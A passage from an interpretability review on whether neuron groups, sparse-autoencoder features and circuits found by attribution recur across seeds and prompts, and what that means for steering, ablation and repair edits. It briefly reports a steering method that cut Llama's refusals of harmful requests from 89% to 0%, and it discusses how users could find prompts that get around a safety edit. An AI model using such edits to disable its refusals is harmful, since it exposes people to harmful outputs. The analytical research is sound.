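Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. SAEs were trained separately on the nine models, and in most layers the cosine between a decoder vector and its best match in another model's SAE averaged 0.91 to 0.93 without any alignment. If the coordinates were randomly rotated, the best match among 4,096 decoder vectors should have a cosine of about 0.16. This may be because the SAEs started from the same weights and many features barely moved during training.

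*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) provides further evidence of shared structure by translating activations from several language models into a common space. A single SAE in that space scored 93.8% to 98.8% on a scale where 0% is the loss with the activations set to zero and 100% is the loss with the model's own SAE. Zeroing the activations usually raises the loss enormously, so a score of 95% can still mean a noticeable increase in loss. If zeroing raised the loss by 8 and the model's own SAE raised it by 0.2, a score of 95% would mean an increase of 0.59. The shared SAE also uses the same features for every model by design, so the result shows that common features can work, but not that separately trained SAEs would find them.

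Networks can also share an algorithm without having matching components. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes how to train differently built transformers to follow the same program. These transformers have two to six layers and two to eight attention heads per layer, so many of their components cannot be matched one to one. Because the training procedure imposes the program, this shows only that such equivalence is possible. *Position* (2026), which urges researchers to study training dynamics, cites a finding that high-level mechanisms stay consistent while the participating neurons change considerably. It adds that in other settings even the high-level mechanisms vary widely.

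### A group missing from the second model

The claim that six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B promote words beginning with a vowel after "an" is about one network. If a retrained Llama did this with twelve neurons in other layers, or with attention heads, removing the six from the original model would still have the same effect. The retrained model would refute only the broader claim that any model trained this way develops those six neurons.

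If nobody has tested a group's effects, its absence from a retrained model can still be indirect evidence that it is spurious. Suppose 80% of the groups that a method returns are real, real groups recur in 60% of retrained models, and spurious ones recur in 10%. Failing to find a group in one retrained model would then lower the probability that it is real from 80% to 64%. That is a reason to ablate the group in the original model, where a clear result would be much stronger evidence than the failed match.

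A group of neurons or features that recurs in retrained models is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, and researchers have some reason to expect it in the next model they study. But recurrence is easy to overrate, because a group can also recur when both models were trained on the same tokens or when the method favours the same kind of unit every time. Bushnaq and colleagues still put faithfulness first, even though they found that transcoders trained with the usual loss agree across seeds much better than the weight decomposition they developed.

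Ten neurons drawn at random from GPT-2 small would include 0.4 universal neurons on average. Neuron communities could contain a much higher share, because they consist of neurons with high attribution scores, and universal neurons seem to have unusually large effects.

The comparison by Wang and colleagues suggests a way to measure the effect of the model seed. Researchers could extend the split-half test described earlier for Llama's communities by adding a third set of communities, found in a version of the model trained with a new seed. They would pair neurons across the two models by their correlations. If the communities agreed less across the models than across the two halves, the difference would estimate the seed's effect.

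## Interventions built on unstable groups

Ablating the "Dallas Texas" group that ADAG found made the model much less likely to answer "Austin". Results like this are the main reason to believe that a group matters. But if a second run of the same method returned a different group, and ablating that group had the same effect, neither result would show that the model needs the specific members of the group that was ablated.

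### Similar steering vectors from different circuits

Steering means adding a vector to a model's residual stream while it generates text, to encourage or suppress a behaviour. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) builds such vectors from circuits of SAE features. It compares prompts that involve the target behaviour, such as toxic text, with contrast prompts that don't. The method draws an edge between two features in successive dictionaries if both are active on the same prompt and their decoder vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.1. It keeps 30 edges that occur more often on the target prompts, then averages the decoder vectors of the features on those edges in each layer to get that layer's steering vector.

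The stability test used two new sets of target and contrast examples to rebuild the circuits for Gemma-2-2B. Sycophancy here means choosing the answer the user seems to favour.

| Measure | Toxicity | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index, edges | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Jaccard index, features | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Cosine similarity, steering vectors | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Reduction in the behaviour | 0.175 ± 0.011 | 0.073 ± 0.003 |

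The reduction is the fall in the average probability of toxic text or of the sycophantic answer. It hardly changed between the two draws, although the edges did. Each overlap comes from a single pair of circuits, which had less in common with the paper's original circuit than with each other. Their average edge overlap with the original was 0.43 for toxicity and 0.22 for sycophancy, and the cosines were 0.83 and 0.77. The original circuits still had almost the same effects, at 0.167 for toxicity and 0.070 for sycophancy.

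### Why averages agree when their members differ

This is partly because the steering vector depends only on which features are in the circuit, so two circuits with the same features but different edges give identical vectors.

Averaging can also make two vectors agree when their circuits have no features in common. Suppose that every decoder vector has length 1 and that a fraction c of its squared length lies along one common direction. The rest is independent, so it is at right angles to the rest of every other vector. Any two of these vectors then have a cosine of c. An average of n vectors keeps the common part in full, but the independent parts mostly cancel, leaving a squared length of only (1 − c)/n. The averages of two disjoint sets therefore have a cosine of

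c / (c + (1 − c)/n).

With c = 0.2 and n = 50, this is 0.2/0.216 = 0.93. The individual vectors have a cosine of only 0.2, so a search for matching features would find none.

CircuitSteer averages fewer vectors than this. Thirty edges for toxicity in Gemma involved 33 features over four layers, or about eight per layer, and the averages of two disjoint sets of eight would have a cosine of only 0.67. But the circuits also share features. If the decoder vectors had no common direction, the cosine would equal the fraction of features the two sets share, which is about 0.92 for toxicity and 0.77 for sycophancy. Shared features alone can therefore account for the observed cosine of 0.90 for toxicity. The observed 0.97 for sycophancy is well above 0.77, so those features probably do have a common direction.

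If the behaviour depends on a direction shared by the two circuits' steering vectors, many different samples of features will steer it equally well. A stable effect is then evidence for the direction but only weak evidence about the circuit. An experimenter could check this by splitting one vector into the part along the other and the remainder, then steering with each part. At a cosine of 0.93, the remainder has 14% of the squared length. If steering with the remainder has no effect, the features that differ between the circuits are irrelevant to the result.

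As a control in the same paper, Saadatinia and colleagues replaced the trained dictionary with a random projection. At the same steering strength, toxicity in Gemma fell by 0.062, compared with 0.075 for the full method. The uncertainty reported for a similar result implies a standard error of about 0.04, so the two reductions are indistinguishable. A reduction in toxicity can therefore reveal little about the features behind it. On sycophancy, and on both tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, the random projection gave no usable result, which is better evidence that the learned features matter there. The researchers acknowledge that their edges only approximate causal influence. They base their causal case on such controls, which test parts of the method and not individual edges.

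The effect also isn't always stable. With the same target prompts but new contrast prompts of the same kind, the reduction in sycophancy fell from 0.070 to 0.014, and the new vector had a cosine similarity of 0.45 with the original. With ordinary web pages as the contrast, the effect on sycophancy disappeared, while toxicity still fell by 0.118 despite an edge overlap of 0.07. The paper attributes the failure with web pages to their format, since the sycophancy prompts are multiple-choice questions. That can't explain the smaller reduction with new contrast prompts of the same kind.

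### Repairing repetition loops

Google's Gemma 4 models sometimes get stuck repeating themselves when they write long lists. When asked for the 88 constellations, one of them gave "Volans" for 41 entries. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by editing a few components. They recorded answers that looped and computed each neuron's attribution score for the repeated token.

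Lazaridis and colleagues found that the scores varied greatly between recordings of the same prompt. In the two models they checked, the rank correlation between recordings averaged 0.06 and 0.12, and the overlap between the top 100 neurons averaged 0.10 and 0.21. They therefore used the rankings only to suggest candidate edits, and chose among these by generating complete answers with each edit in place. They then tested the chosen edits, without further changes, on six prompts not used in the selection, with new sampling seeds.

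Five random edits per model served as a comparison, each matching the chosen edit in layers, operation and number of components. The table shows how many of 96 answers looped. The 26B model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks.

| Model | Components edited | No edit | Chosen edit | Random edits (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons | 6 | 1 | 4.6 |
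| E4B | 3 neurons | 18 | 2 | 14.6 |
| 26B | 3 experts | 9 | 6 | 5.6 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 13 | 3 | 8.6 |

The edit to E4B clearly did better than its random controls. In the 26B model, random edits worked about as well as the chosen one, so there is no reason to think those three experts are special. Random edits also reduced looping somewhat in the 31B model. Without that control, the authors might have credited the whole improvement to the neurons they chose.

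Testing on new prompts was just as important. In E2B, reversing the sign of one neuron's output eliminated all 13 loops in the 128 answers used for selection. On the new prompts, the same edit prevented five of the six loops but caused three others, leaving four. The number of answers that ended normally also fell, from 90 to 81 of 96.

Even the successful edits have narrow support. All the loops occurred on four prompts that paraphrase ones used for selection, and the two entirely new prompts produced no loops with or without the edits. After accounting for variation between prompts, the reduction over all four models was 8.9 percentage points (95% interval 1.8 to 18.0), but the interval for each model separately included zero.

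Neurons that rank highly on several prompts may not be the best ones to edit. In the 31B model, ablating neurons that ranked highly on both of two prompts reduced the number of loops in 64 answers from 13 to between 9 and 11. Ablating the combined top neurons from each prompt left none. The comparison isn't fair, because the combined set had 1,062 neurons and the shared sets had at most 33. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the recurring members of a group produce its effect, especially when neurons can replace one another, as in the "an" community.

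### Ablating a feature's match in another dictionary

The two studies above changed the prompts and kept the dictionary or the neurons fixed. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, changed the dictionary seed, using the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li trained five dictionaries per setting and matched their features by decoder vector. For each pair of matched features, Li ablated one feature, separately ablated its match, and compared the changes in the model's output. If δ is the first change and δ′ the second, the error is

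Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²,

summed over 500 images, and a pair passes if this is at most 0.25. Two changes of equal size pass only if their cosine is at least 0.875. A match is strong if the encoder and decoder cosines both exceed 0.7.

| Setting | Pairs that pass | Strong matches that pass | Features that pass in all four other dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% | 59% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% | 79% | 33% |
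| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 70% | 89% | 58% |

No weak match passed, and neither did any of the 4,608 pairs in which Li shuffled the partners. A strong match is therefore evidence that an ablation will carry over, but not a guarantee. The settings differ in several ways, so the table can't isolate the effect of the layer or the dictionary size. The layer 6 dictionaries also had an average of 552 features active at once, far more than most dictionaries for language models.

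Splitting doesn't seem to explain the failures. When Li allowed up to eight features of the second dictionary to stand in for one feature of the first, the number of passing pairs in the last setting rose only from 1,790 to 1,795.

A better explanation is that matched features can point the same way but respond to different inputs. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two dictionaries can both reconstruct the activations exactly and still contain features with identical decoder vectors that are never active together. They also show that if the later layers are linear, the similarity between two features' effects on the output equals the similarity of their activations times the cosine between the output changes that their decoder vectors cause. The effects therefore can't be more similar than the activations, even if the decoder vectors are identical.

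This suggests a cheaper test, which Li also tried. Let c be the decoder cosine, ρ the similarity of the two features' activations, and r the ratio of their overall strengths. The error at the layer itself, before any later layer has run, is

1 + r² − 2rcρ.

With r = 1, c = 0.95 and ρ = 0.85, the error is 0.385, so the pair would fail despite its close decoder match. Outcome predictions based on this error were wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs in each setting.

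Substitution is another way to test a match. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) replaces a feature in one layer's reconstruction with its match from another layer and measures the language model's loss. The same procedure could compare two seeds at a single layer. Any such test needs a chance baseline. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares every stability score with the score for random dictionaries. It reports cases where reconstruction seemed to have converged while decoder similarity was within 1.5% of the random level.

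A feature that recurs across settings is not necessarily a reliable target for intervention either. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) studied translation-related features in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. In each model, 22 features appeared in all four discovery settings, but only one of them consistently improved translation when amplified and harmed it when ablated.

### Steering and unlearning scores

Comparisons of whole dictionaries are less direct evidence, because they measure how well interventions work on average and don't follow individual features. Jedryszek and Crook steered Pythia-70M with features from an ordinary dictionary and from one trained with their weight penalty, which had raised the share of features that recur across seeds. Steering succeeded in 6.3% of trials with the ordinary dictionary and 13.0% with the penalized one. But they excluded 115 of the 300 features sampled from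 the penalized dictionary because those features had no valid description. If all of those had failed, the rate would be 8.0%, too close to 6.3% to count as an improvement. Jedryszek and Crook attribute the gain mainly to the penalty removing weak and redundant features. They did not steer with the same feature from two seeds.

Ghosh and colleagues tested several interventions on dictionaries trained with different amounts of data. One was targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which ablates the features most related to one class, such as a profession, and checks whether this harms the classifier for that class more than classifiers for other classes. After only 5 million activations, when hardly any BatchTopK features matched the reference dictionary, the TPP score was already close to the reference score. Scores for unlearning, which suppresses features to remove knowledge of a subject, varied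 much more and did not consistently improve with more data.

The TPP test is too noisy for its result to establish that different features support equally good interventions. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the test five times on one fixed dictionary. With 50 features ablated, the score averaged 0.094, and two single scores had to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. With 500 features ablated, scores fell as dictionaries trained for longer. At several other settings, the best-scoring of four dictionary designs was different for each of three training seeds.

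### Three claims about an intervention

Researchers can make at least three claims after a successful edit, and each one needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Must the same members return? |
|---|---|---|
| The edit works on the tested prompts | Comparison with the unedited model over several sampling seeds; checks for side effects | No |
| The edit will work on new prompts | An edit frozen before testing; separate prompts, including new kinds; uncertainty that allows for variation between prompts | No, if the edit stays fixed |
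| The group is the mechanism | Several size-matched random groups; tests of necessity and sufficiency; repeated discovery with new seeds and prompts; tests of rival groups | Yes, unless redundancy explains the changes |

Side effects belong in the first row because an edit can suppress a behaviour by damaging the text. Saadatinia and colleagues cut Llama's refusals of harmful requests from 89% to 0% and describe the result as coherent compliance. But median perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, rose 2.7-fold, from 13.4 to 35.7, and in their main experiments they rejected any increase above 1.5-fold. At a weaker setting, where perplexity did not rise, refusals fell only to 78%. They also detected refusals by keywords, so incoherent text would count as compliance.

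For new prompts, the choice of test matters more than the number of answers. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) replaced the places and objects in sentences from the name task with words absent from the SAE's training data. The average effect of ablating a feature fell only slightly, from 0.89 to 0.79 logits, although some features lost much more than others. This is good evidence that the effects carry over to new words in a familiar sentence, but weaker evidence that they carry over to new kinds of sentence, where a circuit might even favour the wrong answer, as the senators circuit did on the teachers prompt.

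A fixed edit is just as effective even if a second run would have chosen different neurons. Repeating the discovery step matters when the claim is about the method, for example that anyone who runs it will get a working edit. The sycophancy results show that a run can fail to produce one.

The claim about mechanism is the hardest to support. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found that a single random control isn't enough. It drew random groups of attention heads with eight additional seeds, and the results hardly varied in OLMo 1B but depended heavily on the draw in Pythia 1B. Even the five random edits per Gemma model are few, because an edit with no special effect would beat all five by chance one time in six.

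When two runs return different groups, ablating each group alone and then both together can show whether they are backups for each other or each contain something necessary, and in both cases neither group is the whole mechanism.

### Practical repairs and safety claims

It is reasonable to use unstable groups to repair a fault that researchers can observe, and the alternatives also have drawbacks. Lazaridis and colleagues found that a repetition penalty of 1.30, which lowers the probability of words already used, ruined code generation in E4B. In that model, a method that trains on preferred answers left the number of loops unchanged at 18 of 96, while the three-neuron edit reduced it to two. On another model, Qwen3.5-4B, the same training removed more loops than an edit did. An engineer can choose between these options by testing them, without knowing whether the edited neurons are the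 only ones that could have worked. The tests must be large enough to detect harm, however. None of the edits caused a detectable loss on three general benchmarks, but the interval for E2B on one of them ran from a loss of 8.4 points to a gain of 1.6.

Success on a set of prompts supports safety claims much less than it supports claims about those prompts, because safety claims usually concern situations that nobody has tested. Even without selection, zero failures in 128 independent trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.3%. Users who want the behaviour back will also search for prompts on which the edit fails. If the model has redundant components, suppressing the group from one run may leave another route to the same behaviour, and ordinary prompts may never reveal it.

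An edit can also replace a failure with one that is harder to detect. When Lazaridis and colleagues let the two larger Gemma models write longer answers, the edits mostly turned exact repetition into endless self-correction, in which the model kept revising the same uncertain fact. The loop detector missed much of this. Averages can also hide problems. Ghosh and colleagues, summarising earlier work, note that unstable features carry little predictive signal. A rare one could still be decisive in the few cases that matter for safety.

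A safety claim also has to hold after the model or the dictionary changes. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) finds that a feature for the same token can be necessary in one family of dictionaries and redundant in another, and recommends repeating ablation tests after any change of dictionary. Retraining the language model is a larger change. McCann used the effects of ten components in one small two-layer transformer to predict their effects in versions trained from other seeds, and the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69.

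An edit based on an unstable group can still be one safeguard among several, if developers test it adversarially and repeat the tests after each update. To claim that the edit has removed a dangerous ability, researchers would also have to find the group again using several seeds and sets of prompts, ablate all the versions together, and show that neither new prompts nor a small amount of further training brings the ability back.
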